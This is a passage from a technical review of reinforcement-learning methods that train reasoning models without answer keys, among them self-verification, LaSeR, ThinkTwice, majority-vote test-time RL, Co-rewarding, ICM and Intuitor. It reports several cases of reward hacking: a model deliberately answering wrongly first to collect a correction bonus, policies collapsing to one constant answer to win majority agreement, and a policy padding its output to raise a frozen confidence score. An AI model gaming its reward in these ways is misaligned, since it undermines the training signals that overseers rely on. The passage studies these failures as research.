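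Xiong and colleagues therefore used the answer key to filter the examples and supply the training reward. They also used it to help choose the final model, through a validation set of 10,000 problems. The model used its own verdict only during inference, to decide whether to revise, and that verdict set no reward in training. The researchers say this plainly, although their abstract describes the method as using "only self-generated data", which is true of the text but not of the labels that came from the key.

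### How much the verdict helped

The clearest evidence that the verdict helps comes from the fine-tuning stage, where the researchers trained a comparison model on the same number of examples but without verdicts. Revision lowered the comparison model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 71.6% to 70.4% and raised the accuracy of the model with verdicts from 72.6% to 77.2%. Both models corrected wrong answers on 5.0% of the problems, so the whole advantage in revision came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The comparison model did this on 6.2% of the problems, and the model with verdicts did it on 0.4%.

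After PPO, the fairest comparison is with a model that went through PPO but answered only once.

| Benchmark | PPO, single answer | PPO with verdicts, first answer | PPO with verdicts, final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 79.4% | 75.8% | 80.2% |
| OlympiadBench | 39.5% | 41.0% | 43.4% |
| Minerva Math | 33.1% | 34.0% | 38.4% |

On MATH-500, the correcting model's advantage is four problems out of 500, and it needed revisions to make up for worse first answers. Its gains of 3.9 and 5.3 points on the harder sets are more convincing, although it also writes more text for each problem. After about 100 training steps, most of the further improvement came from better first answers rather than revision.

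### What if the verdict were the reward?

On MATH-500, the final PPO model marked 98.6% of its right answers as right but only 47.6% of its wrong ones as wrong. Since 75.8% of its first answers were right, the results for 1,000 similar problems would be roughly as follows.

| First answers | Judged correct | Judged wrong | Effect of revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 758 right | 747 | 11 | 4 become wrong |
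| 242 wrong | 127 | 115 | 48 become right |

The final count is 758 − 4 + 48 = 802, which matches the reported accuracy of 80.2%. The 127 wrong answers that the model accepts do not lower this figure, because they would also have counted as wrong without the check. A poor detector of errors can therefore still be useful for correction, provided it rarely flags correct answers as wrong.

In training, those same 127 acceptances would matter. If the verdict were the reward, 874 answers would earn it, and about one in seven of them would be wrong. More than half of all wrong answers would earn the same reward as a right one. The harder sets look worse:

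| Benchmark | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | J | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 98.6% | 52.4% | 0.46 | 15% |
| OlympiadBench | 97.8% | 60.7% | 0.37 | 47% |
| Minerva Math | 94.2% | 67.6% | 0.27 | 58% |

J is positive throughout, so by Rad and colleagues' formula, training would still move in the right direction if the errors were random and the rates stayed fixed, but neither condition is likely to hold. With an answer key, GRPO learns nothing from a problem that the policy always gets wrong. If the policy instead judges its own answers and accepts about half of the wrong ones, it might accept four of eight rollouts, which gives those four an advantage of +1 and the others −1. Training would then make the mistakes it accepted more likely.

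The rates would probably also change, because the policy writes the verdict. If favourable verdicts were rewarded, training would make them more likely until the model accepted everything and J fell to zero. A frozen copy of the model, like the judge Pang and colleagues used, would avoid this particular problem.

Even when the reward was based on the answer key, PPO did not reliably improve the model's verdicts on its own answers. The share of wrong MATH-500 answers that the model caught rose from 47.7% after fine-tuning to 56.4% at step 100, then fell back to 47.6% at step 220. On the two harder sets, the share ended lower than it began. Xiong and colleagues suggest that fixing a wrong answer is harder than keeping a right one, so PPO favours accepting the first attempt.

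They also tried to encourage correction with a reward of 1.5 for a wrong answer followed by a right one and 1 for any other right final answer. The model learned to answer wrongly first and then correct itself, which earned the larger reward. After 150 steps, it got 18.6% of MATH-500 right on the first attempt and 77.6% on the final one. The model exploited the reward even though it came from a perfectly accurate answer key. Unlike SCoRe, this scheme gave the first attempt no reward of its own.

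### Llama models and an outside judge

Xiong and colleagues repeated the experiment with two versions of Llama 3 8B. Llama-3-8B-it is a general instruction-tuned model, and Llama-3-SFT had further training on mathematics. They split the task into two turns and trained the models to output the verdict as a yes or no, without written reasoning.

| Model and test | Prompting only, first → final | With verdict training, first → final |
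|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-it, MATH | 20.7% → 22.0% | 22.6% → 27.9% |
| Llama-3-SFT, MATH | 36.2% → 35.3% | 37.1% → 40.3% |
| Llama-3-8B-it, GSM8K | 64.0% → 48.1% | 73.2% → 78.2% |
| Llama-3-SFT, GSM8K | 74.6% → 67.4% | 76.1% → 79.2% |

Prompting helped only in the first row, where the model got most problems wrong and had few right answers to lose. Verdict training helped in every row, but the verdicts could still improve a lot. With its own verdicts, Llama-3-SFT's accuracy on MATH rose by 3.2 points during revision, about a third of the 9.7-point gain when the answer key supplied them.

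The researchers also trained an external reward model on the same data and used it to decide when the original Llama-3-SFT should revise. Accuracy on MATH rose from 36.2% to 39.2%, which was 1.1 points below the self-rewarding model's final accuracy. Almost all of that gap came from the self-rewarding model's better first answers. The external model was better at catching errors, recognising 88.4% of wrong answers compared with 76.4% for the self-rewarding model, though it recognised slightly fewer right answers (66.9% compared with 70.0%). Youden's J, the sum of the two rates minus 1, was 0.55 for the external model and 0.46 for the self-rewarding model.

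A distribution shift like the one in SCoRe's experiments caused part of the gap in error detection. The verdict examples came from the original Llama-3-SFT, and fine-tuning had changed how the model answered. When the self-rewarding model judged the original model's answers instead of its own, it caught 86.7% of the wrong ones, nearly as many as the external judge.

Changing the mix of training examples, by contrast, made the model stricter but did not make it better at telling right answers from wrong ones. With equal numbers of right and wrong first answers, the model recognised 72.1% of right answers and 75.3% of wrong ones. With about half as many right answers in the mix, it recognised 63.6% and 82.4%, and J went from 0.47 to 0.46.

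When a stronger model, Llama-3.1-70B, wrote the revisions for the training examples, the accuracy of Llama-3-8B-it's first answers on MATH rose from 22.6% to 28.3%. But the model became much worse at judging its answers, and recognised only 36.7% of its correct answers as correct, down from 63.6%.

Huang and colleagues argued that self-correction should be compared with methods that use the same number of answers, since a vote among several answers also raises accuracy. Xiong and colleagues made that comparison on MATH with Llama-3-8B-it. A vote among 64 independent answers got 40.4% right, while voting after self-correction got 42.8%. The second method used an average of only 26.4 answers per problem because the model often stopped after its first attempt. The correcting model had also gone through DPO, which slightly improved its first answers.

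### LaSeR: reading the verdict from one token

Writing out a check for every answer is expensive. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LaSeR*, obtain a verdict from a single additional token. When a model finishes an answer, it can still calculate how probable each token would be as the next one. LaSeR looks at a reserved token that the model has no use for. The original Qwen2.5-7B gives this token a log-probability of about −23 whatever the problem or answer. The self-reward is

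score = 0.1 × (log-probability of the reserved token + 23)

During reinforcement learning, a squared-error penalty pushes the score towards 1 when an answer matches the answer key and towards 0 when it doesn't. A score of 1 requires the token's log-probability to rise to −13, a probability of about two in a million. The token is then about 22,000 times as likely after a right answer as after a wrong one, but the model still almost never writes it. At inference, a score above 0.5 counts as judging the answer correct.

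Like DPO, LaSeR uses a log-ratio in place of the reward. LaSeR's log-ratio covers only the verdict token, and the extra term that DPO has to cancel is close to zero because the original model gives that token almost no probability. LaSeR can therefore score an answer without comparing it to a second one. The score also avoids the tendency of whole-answer log-ratios to grow with the answer's length.

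Yang and colleagues trained three models on a collection of mathematics problems with an answer key. They measured the models' verdicts with an F1 score, here the harmonic mean of the share of right answers a model accepts and the share of wrong answers it rejects, so a model that accepts everything scores zero.

| Starting model | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, LaSeR | Verdict F1, GRPO | Verdict F1, LaSeR |
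|---|---|---|---|---|
| OctoThinker-3B | 30.8% | 32.8% | 51.0 | 72.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.8% | 42.7% | 49.2 | 79.6 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | 45.0% | 45.5% | 38.8 | 77.6 |

The verdicts improved far more than the answers did. By the same measure, the PPO model of Xiong and colleagues would score 64 on MATH-500, compared with 83 for LaSeR's Qwen2.5-7B. The comparison is rough because the two models started from different versions of Qwen and judged different answers.

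LaSeR does use the self-reward in training. After a warm-up, the self-reward contributes a tenth of each rollout's advantage and the answer key contributes the rest. Leaving out the self-reward lowered average accuracy by 0.4 points for OctoThinker, 1.6 for Qwen and 0.1 for Open-Reasoner-Zero. The self-reward also depends on the answer key, which was used to train it.

The results don't suggest that a model has a special ability to detect its own errors. Yang and colleagues trained a separate reward model from Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B on 500,000 of the LaSeR model's answers. The reward model judged the LaSeR model's answers slightly better than the LaSeR model itself did, with an F1 of 78.9 against 77.6. LaSeR's advantage is that it needs no second model. LaSeR's scores tend to be higher for shorter answers. Right answers are often shorter than wrong ones, so this tendency may partly reflect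 real quality, but a policy trained more heavily on the score might learn to be brief instead of correct.

Outside mathematics, the model's verdicts were less reliable. The first version of *LaSeR* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen3-4B on general reasoning questions and used a 1.5-billion-parameter model to check its answers against reference answers. The F1 score of Qwen3-4B's verdicts reached only 65 to 70 during training. Adding the self-reward to the advantage made performance worse, so the researchers left it out. They suspect that the model reasons less well in these subjects and that the small checker's labels were noisy.

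Other research makes both explanations plausible. In their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) conclude that a language model's skill as a judge is closely related to its skill at reasoning, especially in mathematics and code. They also find that reward models often do badly on unfamiliar subjects, difficulty levels and reasoning styles.

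### ThinkTwice: training without a verdict

ThinkTwice, by Jiao and colleagues, drops the verdict and alternates between two GRPO updates. In the first, the model solves a batch of problems and earns a reward for each answer that matches the answer key. The algorithm then randomly picks one of the model's solutions to each problem. In the second update, the model receives that solution with a general instruction to review and improve it, writes a group of revisions, and earns the same reward for each correct final answer.

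The paper describes this as training "without correctness signals or critique annotations". That is true of the prompt, which never indicates whether the first solution was right, but the reward in both updates comes from an answer key. The training problems come from MATH.

The main results use pass@4, the estimated chance that at least one of four solutions is right. This is more lenient than ordinary accuracy because it doesn't require identifying which of the four is right. The averages below cover five mathematics benchmarks. DAPO is a variant of GRPO.

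| Model and training | Before revision | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no further training | 56.0% | 64.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 62.2% | 67.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, DAPO | 64.5% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, ThinkTwice | 65.6% | 71.9% |
| OLMo3-7B, GRPO | 62.5% | 66.1% |
| OLMo3-7B, ThinkTwice | 64.2% | 69.4% |

Every model improved with revision, including those not trained to revise. For Qwen3-4B, revision added 6.3 points after ThinkTwice training and 5.2 after GRPO, so most of the benefit came without ThinkTwice's second update. The gap between the two methods' gains was larger on AIME, where revision raised the score from 44.1% to 60.4% after ThinkTwice and from 39.1% to 48.9% after GRPO.

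Early in training, the second update mostly taught the model to fix mistakes. As its first solutions improved and left fewer mistakes to fix, it increasingly learned to preserve and shorten right answers. The share of right answers that revision made wrong fell almost to zero. ThinkTwice also fixed a larger share of wrong answers than GRPO did throughout training, which suggests that it avoided the collapse Kumar and colleagues described, in which a model stops changing its answers.

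Jiao and colleagues also had each trained model revise the others' solutions, and ThinkTwice produced the best results whichever model had written the first attempt.

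## Test-time reinforcement learning: the majority answer as the reward

Every training method in the previous section needed an answer key. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) instead has the policy answer the same question many times and treats the most common answer as correct. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on a benchmark's questions without the answers, then tested them on the same benchmark.

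For each question, the algorithm has four steps.

1. The policy samples 64 answers.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each. The most common one becomes the pseudo-label, even if it has less than half the votes.
3. The algorithm keeps 32 of the rollouts and gives each a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 otherwise.
4. GRPO updates the policy.

Training goes through the questions 10 to 80 times, depending on the benchmark. Each pass uses a new majority vote, so the labels can improve along with the policy.

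### A worked vote

The right answer to the counting problem from the previous section is 24. The table shows the advantages that GRPO would compute from three possible votes, each among eight answers sampled from the policy.

| Votes | Pseudo-label | Each "24" | Each "38" | Each other answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: three for 24, two for 38, three other answers with one each | 24 | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
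| B: three for 24, four for 38, one for 20 | 38 | −1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| C: one for 24, two for 38, five other answers with one each | 38 | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 |

In vote A, the policy is right only three times out of eight, but its mistakes are scattered, so the right answer still wins. All eight rewards match those an answer key would have given. Vote B also has three right answers, but most of the mistakes are the same wrong answer, 38, which wins the vote. Only the rollout that answered 20 gets the correct reward, and training makes 38 more likely. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this feedback loop, in which a popular wrong answer gains a larger share of the vote in each round.

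Vote C also has the wrong label, but five of its eight rewards are correct, because five wrong answers differ from the label and earn 0. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit" and use it to explain why TTRL works on hard problems. When they began training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, the pseudo-label was right for only 37% of the problems, but 92% of the rewards were right. The most common answer got 16.6% of the votes on average, so most answers earned 0.

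The 92% is only slightly better than a checker that rejected everything, which would have been right about 87% of the time because the model answered about 13% of AIME questions correctly. Whenever the label is wrong, every right rollout earns 0 while some wrong ones earn 1, so Youden's J is negative for that problem however many lucky hits there are. In vote C, the largest upward push still goes to a wrong answer. Lucky hits can limit the damage from a wrong label, and a policy that never solves a problem has no accuracy to lose on it, but the useful learning has to come from problems where the label is right.

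### Results on the test questions

Zuo and colleagues trained a separate copy of each model for each benchmark and averaged its accuracy over 16 answers per question. GPQA is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

| Model, before → after TTRL | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 35.6% → 68.1% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
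| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9% → 24.0% | 32.6% → 59.3% | 55.8% → 83.2% | 33.2% → 37.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6% → 10.0% | 23.3% → 32.3% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, without long reasoning | 26.9% → 46.7% | 57.8% → 69.1% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |

DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B, a reasoning model that had already been through expensive post-training, rose from 51.7% to 69.2% on AIME. Mistral-Nemo fell from 0.8% to zero on the same benchmark. Gains on GPQA were small, perhaps because its questions have only a few answer options, so wrong answers can't spread out much.

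These scores do not measure how well the models would do on new questions. With 64 answers per pass and 80 passes, a model produced about 5,000 answers to each AIME problem before the test. Training this way makes sense for someone who has a fixed set of hard questions and wants the best answers to them. For general use, it matters more that Qwen2.5-Math-7B also improved on the benchmarks it hadn't trained on.

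After training, a single answer from Qwen2.5-Math-7B was more accurate on average than a majority vote among 64 answers from the original model, even though the original model's majority vote had supplied the first labels. On MATH-500, the trained model was nearly as accurate as a copy trained on the same questions with the true answers.

Some of this improvement probably has little to do with mathematics. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems and 22.3% of the hardest, a gap so small that something other than difficulty probably caused many of the failures. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072, so many may have been cut off before they were finished. After TTRL, its answers to those problems averaged 624 tokens, and its accuracy on them was 71.2%. Its accuracy on the hardest problems rose only to 39.2%.

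The Qwen2.5 models may also have seen the questions before. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 63.8% on MATH-500 when shown only the first 80% of each question, and it also found signs of contamination on AMC and AIME 2024. If a model has partly memorised the answers, a majority vote can recover them. The Llama model's smaller gains are therefore better evidence that the method works in general.

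### When the majority is wrong

Sampling more answers does not correct a wrong majority. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two kinds of error. The policy's most probable answer may be wrong, or a small sample may happen to produce a different winner. For a question with two possible answers, where the policy gives the right one with probability ρ, the chance that m samples miss the policy's own favourite is at most

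exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²)

With 65 samples, the vote is wrong less than 1% of the time when ρ = 0.7 and more than 99% of the time when ρ = 0.3. The votes look equally decisive either way, so there is generally no way to tell the two cases apart without outside information. Wang and colleagues' method therefore deals only with sampling error, by learning more cautiously from close votes.

Other proposals change how votes become rewards. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer only under strict conditions and uses negative labels to rule answers out. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that rewarding only the majority answer discards information in the other votes. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* checks answers with external tools, which adds evidence that the policy did not produce.

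A trained model can beat its original majority vote, even though votes on one question can't correct a wrong majority. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains this by looking at the whole batch. All questions share the same model parameters, so training on one question also changes the model's output on others. With at least 64 questions in a batch, less than 1% of the change in a question's output came from its own rollouts, and the rest came from the other questions. If wrong labels push the parameters in unrelated directions, their effects mostly cancel, while the effects of right labels add up.

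They tested this by computing two updates from the same rollouts, one with majority labels and one with the answer key. After correction for sampling noise, the expected updates pointed in the same direction on all five models, within the margin of error. In Qwen3-4B-Base's first batch of 256 questions, the majority answer was wrong on 76. The combined update still made right answers more likely on 82% of them.

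On this account, the harm from errors depends on whether they have something in common. When the researchers randomly reversed 20% of the answer key's rewards, the direction of the expected update didn't change. When they reversed the same share according to answer length, the expected update's cosine similarity with the correct update fell to 0.29, where 1 means the same direction. A misconception that affects many questions could do similar harm.

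Although majority labels and the answer key produced nearly identical updates at each step, training with the key led to higher accuracy over a whole run. After 20 steps, Qwen3-4B-Base's single-answer accuracy on MATH-500 had risen by 23.7 points with majority labels and 26.2 with the key. The accuracy of a vote among 64 answers rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority labels and to 84.5% with the key. The effect of training on majority labels was largely sharpening, since the model mostly learned to give in one attempt the answer it would already have reached by voting.

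Cancellation also needs many varied questions. For this model, the shared signal began to dominate at roughly 40 to 50 questions per batch. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, and TTRL repeats them up to 80 times. Wilson and colleagues expect this kind of repetition to let errors accumulate, so their explanation fits training on large collections of questions better than it fits TTRL's most striking result.

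### Longer training and collapse

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues used the same reward for ordinary training, where the test questions are separate from the training questions. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with 32 rollouts per question and measured its accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC. Majority labels worked about as well as the answer key on two of their three training sets, which contained 12,000 MATH problems and 919 older AIME problems respectively.

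The third set, DAPO, has about 17,400 harder problems. Accuracy at first rose as fast as with the answer key and peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of what training with the key eventually reached. It then collapsed, just as the reward and the policy's KL distance from the original model jumped. By step 1,200 the model answered every question with a few random words and the number 1. The same thing happened on MATH when training continued for more than two passes through the data, and a larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO.

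Because the reward is agreement with the majority answer, a policy that answers 1 to every question earns the maximum reward. Near the start of training, agreement is a fair guide to correctness, and the model can increase it by learning to solve problems. It can also increase agreement by giving the same answer to every question, which may be easier to learn when the problems are hard.

Training on a small test set seems to be safer. On AIME 2024, the model quickly settled on one answer to each problem. Once all the rollouts agree, every advantage is zero and learning stops. Shafayat and colleagues conjecture that this happens before training pushes the model to give the same answer to every problem. They also found that test-time training brought only a limited gain when they compared the trained model's vote with the original model's vote, a stricter test than comparing single answers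 before and after training.

They tried three remedies for the collapse:

- **Early stopping.** Accuracy on all the test sets peaked at about the same step, so holding out 1% of DAPO was enough to find a good stopping point. But this takes around 170 problems with known answers.
- **Fixed labels.** The original model voted once on every question, and training used those labels throughout. The policy could no longer change its labels by changing its answers. Training was stable and performance was comparable to that of the changing labels.
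- **Easier questions.** The researchers kept the easiest third of DAPO. They chose it once by accuracy, which requires an answer key, and once by the size of the majority, which doesn't. Neither version collapsed in three passes through the data, and both did about as well as training with the key on all of DAPO. The reward soon settled at about 0.9, so there was little left to learn from, and the researchers say that collapse could still come later.

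### Co-rewarding: labels from a second view

*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tries to prevent collapse by taking each label from a source other than the rollouts it will be used to score. The paper describes three versions of this method.

In version I, another model rephrases each question. The policy gives eight answers to each wording, and the majority answer to one wording becomes the label for the other. This makes the policy less likely to earn reward for a mistake that depends on the phrasing. But the same policy answers both wordings, so a constant answer would still earn full reward. Version I was stable on MATH but collapsed on DAPO-14k, the English part of DAPO.

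Version II takes the labels from a teacher, a copy of the model that follows the policy slowly:

teacher ← α × teacher + (1 − α) × policy

This averages the teacher's parameters with the policy's. The weight α rises from 0.99 to 0.9999 during training, so the teacher at first moves 1% of the way towards the policy at each step and later only 0.01%. If the policy starts answering 0 to everything, the teacher's majority answers are still its older ones, so answering 0 gets no reward. If the policy kept doing this, the teacher would in principle eventually follow, but at the final rate it would need almost 7,000 steps to get halfway. Version II stayed stable on every training set.

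Version III combines the two, so that the teacher's answers to one wording label the policy's answers to the other.

| Training | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-8B-Base, on DAPO-14k** | | | | |
| Answer key | 86.6% | 87.2% | 61.8% | 24.6% |
| Majority vote | 78.6% | 91.7% | 50.0% | 11.3% |
| Version II | 80.6% | 94.0% | 54.4% | 16.4% |
| Version III | 81.6% | 92.3% | 53.8% | 17.7% |
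| **Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on MATH** | | | | |
| Answer key | 47.0% | 77.9% | 22.1% | 11.7% |
| Majority vote | 46.8% | 78.8% | 20.5% | 9.3% |
| Version I | 50.2% | 79.5% | 23.8% | 10.0% |
| Version III | 51.6% | 79.9% | 25.5% | 10.4% |

Versions II and III clearly beat a plain vote on DAPO-14k, largely because the model trained on plain votes collapsed. In one example, that model worked through a fraction correctly, reached values that add up to 142, and then gave 0 as its final answer.

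The comparison with the answer key is more mixed. The paper highlights the 94.0% on GSM8K, but a plain vote also beat the key there. Before training, the model scored 27.8% on GSM8K but 72.4% on the harder MATH-500, so it may mostly have needed to learn how to present its answers. For Qwen, the key did much better on the other three tests. More surprisingly, version III beat the key on three of four tests for Llama, although the AMC and AIME sets are small.

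Slowly changing labels also seem to be better than fixed ones, which are safe but probably give up some of the improvement. When Zhang and colleagues stopped updating the teacher, Qwen3-8B-Base's GSM8K score after training on DAPO-14k fell from 94.0% to 88.4%, and its MATH-500 score from 80.6% to 78.0%. Wilson and colleagues found that labels from a frozen model were nearly as accurate as current votes but produced much less of the update that the answer key would have produced. Shafayat and colleagues, however, reported comparable performance for fixed labels.

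None of the three versions used an answer key in the reward. Versions I and III used Qwen3-32B, a larger model with its own post-training, to rewrite the questions, while Version II needed no other model.

### Agreement across different questions

A vote measures whether a model's answers to one question agree. Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) looks for agreement among its answers to different questions. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use it to label a whole dataset of true-or-false claims at once. The method searches for the labels with the highest score:

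score = α × (sum of the log-probabilities of each label, given all the others) − (number of contradictions)

The first part, mutual predictability, measures how well a pretrained model can predict each label from the other labelled examples. It is high when a single idea accounts for all the labels. The second part uses simple rules written by people, for example that two different answers to a problem can't both be right.

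One of the paper's examples has two pairs of opposing claims. The first pair is about whether lying or honesty is more harmless, and the second is about whether cheating on software tests or writing correct code is more harmless. The rules allow only one true claim in each pair, which leaves four possible labellings. Two of them are consistent across the pairs, favouring either honesty and correct code or lying and cheating. The pretrained model assigns a higher probability to the labelling that favours honesty and correct code, so that labelling gets the higher score.

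Checking every possible labelling would take too long, so the search starts with eight random labels, then adds or revises one at a time and repairs any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score and sometimes keeps ones that lower it, but less often as the search goes on. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the finished labels.

| Task | ICM labels | Benchmark's own labels | GPT-4o's labels |
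|---|---|---|---|
| Is this GSM8K solution correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% | 75.1% |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% | 81.9% |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 68.0% | 65.5% | 65.2% |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% | 77.0% |

The models were pretrained versions of Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters for GSM8K and 70 billion for TruthfulQA and Alpaca. On GSM8K, they judged solutions rather than solving the problems. One person labeled each Alpaca training pair, while the test labels came from a majority of four people, which helps explain how ICM could do better than human labels. On the blog posts, people were right only 60% of the time.

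ICM can also produce a constant answer, because giving every claim the same label makes the labels easy to predict. Without the contradiction rules, this happened almost every time on Alpaca but rarely on TruthfulQA.

Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a chat assistant. The pretrained Claude 4 Sonnet labelled which response was more helpful, harmless and honest in each of 5,000 pairs. They trained a reward model on those labels and used it to train the assistant with reinforcement learning. The assistant scored about the same on average as one trained with Anthropic's production-quality human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. The scores came from an outside judge not used in training, the production reward model of Claude 4 Opus.

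Tests of the reward models themselves were less favourable. With Claude 4 Sonnet, the reward model trained on 5,000 pairs labelled by ICM beat the one trained on 512 human labels by 6% on average, but did worse than the one trained on 5,000 human labels. On difficult chat and mathematics comparisons, most of the reward models performed close to chance, while the one trained on 5,000 human labels got 66% right.

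ICM's main limit is that it can only bring out ideas that are already natural to the pretrained model. The researchers built poem pairs in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and ICM did no better than chance because the model could not have learned this preference from the poems. People still have to describe the task, supply the rules and check that the model interprets the description as intended. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), a theoretical account of ICM and related methods, calls the search unsupervised but the full training pipeline semi-supervised.

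## Intuitor: the model's confidence as the reward

*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) proposed Intuitor, which rewards a rollout for how confident the policy was at each token. Unlike majority voting, it doesn't need final answers that a program can extract and count, so in principle it can train on any kind of text.

### Self-certainty

At each position in an answer, the policy gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Self-certainty measures how far these probabilities are from a uniform distribution, in which every token is equally likely. For a vocabulary of V tokens with probabilities p, it is

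KL(uniform, policy) = −(1/V) × (sum of log(V × p) over all tokens)

A rollout's self-certainty is the average of this quantity over all its positions.

The table gives three predictions for a vocabulary of four words. It also shows entropy, −(sum of p × log p), the more common measure of uncertainty, which falls as a model becomes more confident.

| Probabilities of the four words | Self-certainty | Entropy |
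|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 0 | 1.39 |
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 2.08 | 0.17 |
| 60%, 39.8%, 0.1%, 0.1% | 2.43 | 0.69 |

In the second row, V × p is 3.88 for the likely word and 0.04 for each of the other three. The logarithms are 1.36 for the likely word and −3.22 for each of the others, and the average of all four is −2.08.

In the third row, the model is split between two words and its entropy is four times as high as in the second row, but its self-certainty is also higher. This happens because self-certainty gives every word equal weight, and the model gives the last two words lower probabilities than in the second row. Real vocabularies can have more than 100,000 tokens, so the score depends heavily on how low a probability the model gives to tokens it would almost never use.

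Zhao and colleagues chose self-certainty because models tend to be less confident on unfamiliar problems. They also chose it because earlier work had found that it was good at picking the best of many answers and was less biased towards long answers than entropy was.

Intuitor replaces the reward in GRPO with this score and keeps the KL penalty. If four rollouts score 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 and 2.3, their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. Scores of 2, 3, 4 and 5 would give the same advantages, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Self-certainty scores almost never tie, so even when all the rollouts are wrong, Intuitor makes the most confident one more likely. With an answer key, those rollouts would all get the same reward, so their advantages would be zero.

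### Results in mathematics and code

Zhao and colleagues trained several models on MATH's 7,500 training problems, once with Intuitor and once with GRPO and the answer key. LiveCodeBench asks a model to write programs, and CRUXEval-O asks it to predict a program's output. Each cell gives accuracy before training, after training with the answer key, and after training with Intuitor.

| Model | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
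|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 9.0 / 56.0 / 53.0% | 0 / 5.6 / 9.9% | 0 / 32.8 / 29.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 54.4 / 63.6 / 61.2% | 9.3 / 8.5 / 15.3% | 23.6 / 34.1 / 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.6 / 75.0 / 75.0% | 2.6 / 20.0 / 19.0% | 17.8 / 53.8 / 57.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.4 / 75.8 / 77.0% | 22.0 / 29.6 / 30.0% | 49.1 / 52.0 / 56.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 43.6 / 49.4 / 47.6% | 10.6 / 12.7 / 13.4% | 26.5 / 26.6 / 29.3% |
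| OLMo-2-7B-SFT | 30.2 / 37.4 / 37.2% | 2.3 / 2.8 / 2.8% | 23.8 / 21.8 / 21.5% |

In mathematics, Intuitor came within about three points of training with the answer key on every model. The paper also emphasises transfer to code. After training only on mathematics, Qwen2.5-3B improved by 6.0 points on LiveCodeBench with Intuitor, but did not improve with the answer key.

That second result depended on the model and the strength of the KL penalty. On the 7B and 14B models, the two methods did about equally well on LiveCodeBench, and on OLMo neither helped much. With the penalty's weight β at 0.005, the 3B model reached 15.3%, but it scored 9.0% with β at 0.0001 and 8.1% with no penalty, both below its starting score. Some of the gain may come from the model attempting the task at all. In one of the paper's examples, the original model returned only the placeholder "YOUR CODE HERE", but after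 40 steps of Intuitor training it wrote a correct program.

The mathematics gains came early. After 10 of the 58 training steps with Intuitor, Qwen2.5-3B had reached 61.8% on MATH-500, slightly more than its final 61.2%. Training with the answer key had reached 59.6% by then and continued to improve. This suggests using confidence as a warm-up. One pass through the data with Intuitor followed by one with the key gave 67.2%, compared with 64.4% for two passes with the key. Averaging the two kinds of advantage in the same run did slightly worse than using the key alone.

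### Live and frozen scorers

A policy rewarded for confidence might learn to write things that are easy to be confident about. Zhao and colleagues argue that this kind of reward hacking is harder when the confidence score comes from the current policy. To test this, they trained one policy on scores from a frozen copy of the base model and another on its own current scores.

After about 100 updates, the policy with the frozen scorer learned to add a second, already solved problem to its answers. The extra text raised its average score, but its answers became much longer and its accuracy collapsed. The policy with the live scorer stayed stable. According to the paper, this is because a frozen scorer is a fixed target, so the policy can keep searching for text the scorer overrates, whereas a live scorer changes along with the policy.

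Freezing had the opposite effect for majority voting, where fixed labels prevented collapse. This is probably because a frozen label is a single answer that the policy can only match or miss, while a frozen scorer assigns a number to any text, including text the original model would never have written.

A live scorer alone does not keep training stable, however. With the original settings, the 7B model also solved the given problem and then started on an unrelated one, increasingly often as training went on. Zhao and colleagues stabilized training by simplifying the prompt, cutting the learning rate to a third and sampling more rollouts per problem. Intuitor's reward uses no answer key, but noticing and fixing such a failure takes a person or a labelled test. The accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B without instruction tuning stayed near zero throughout training.

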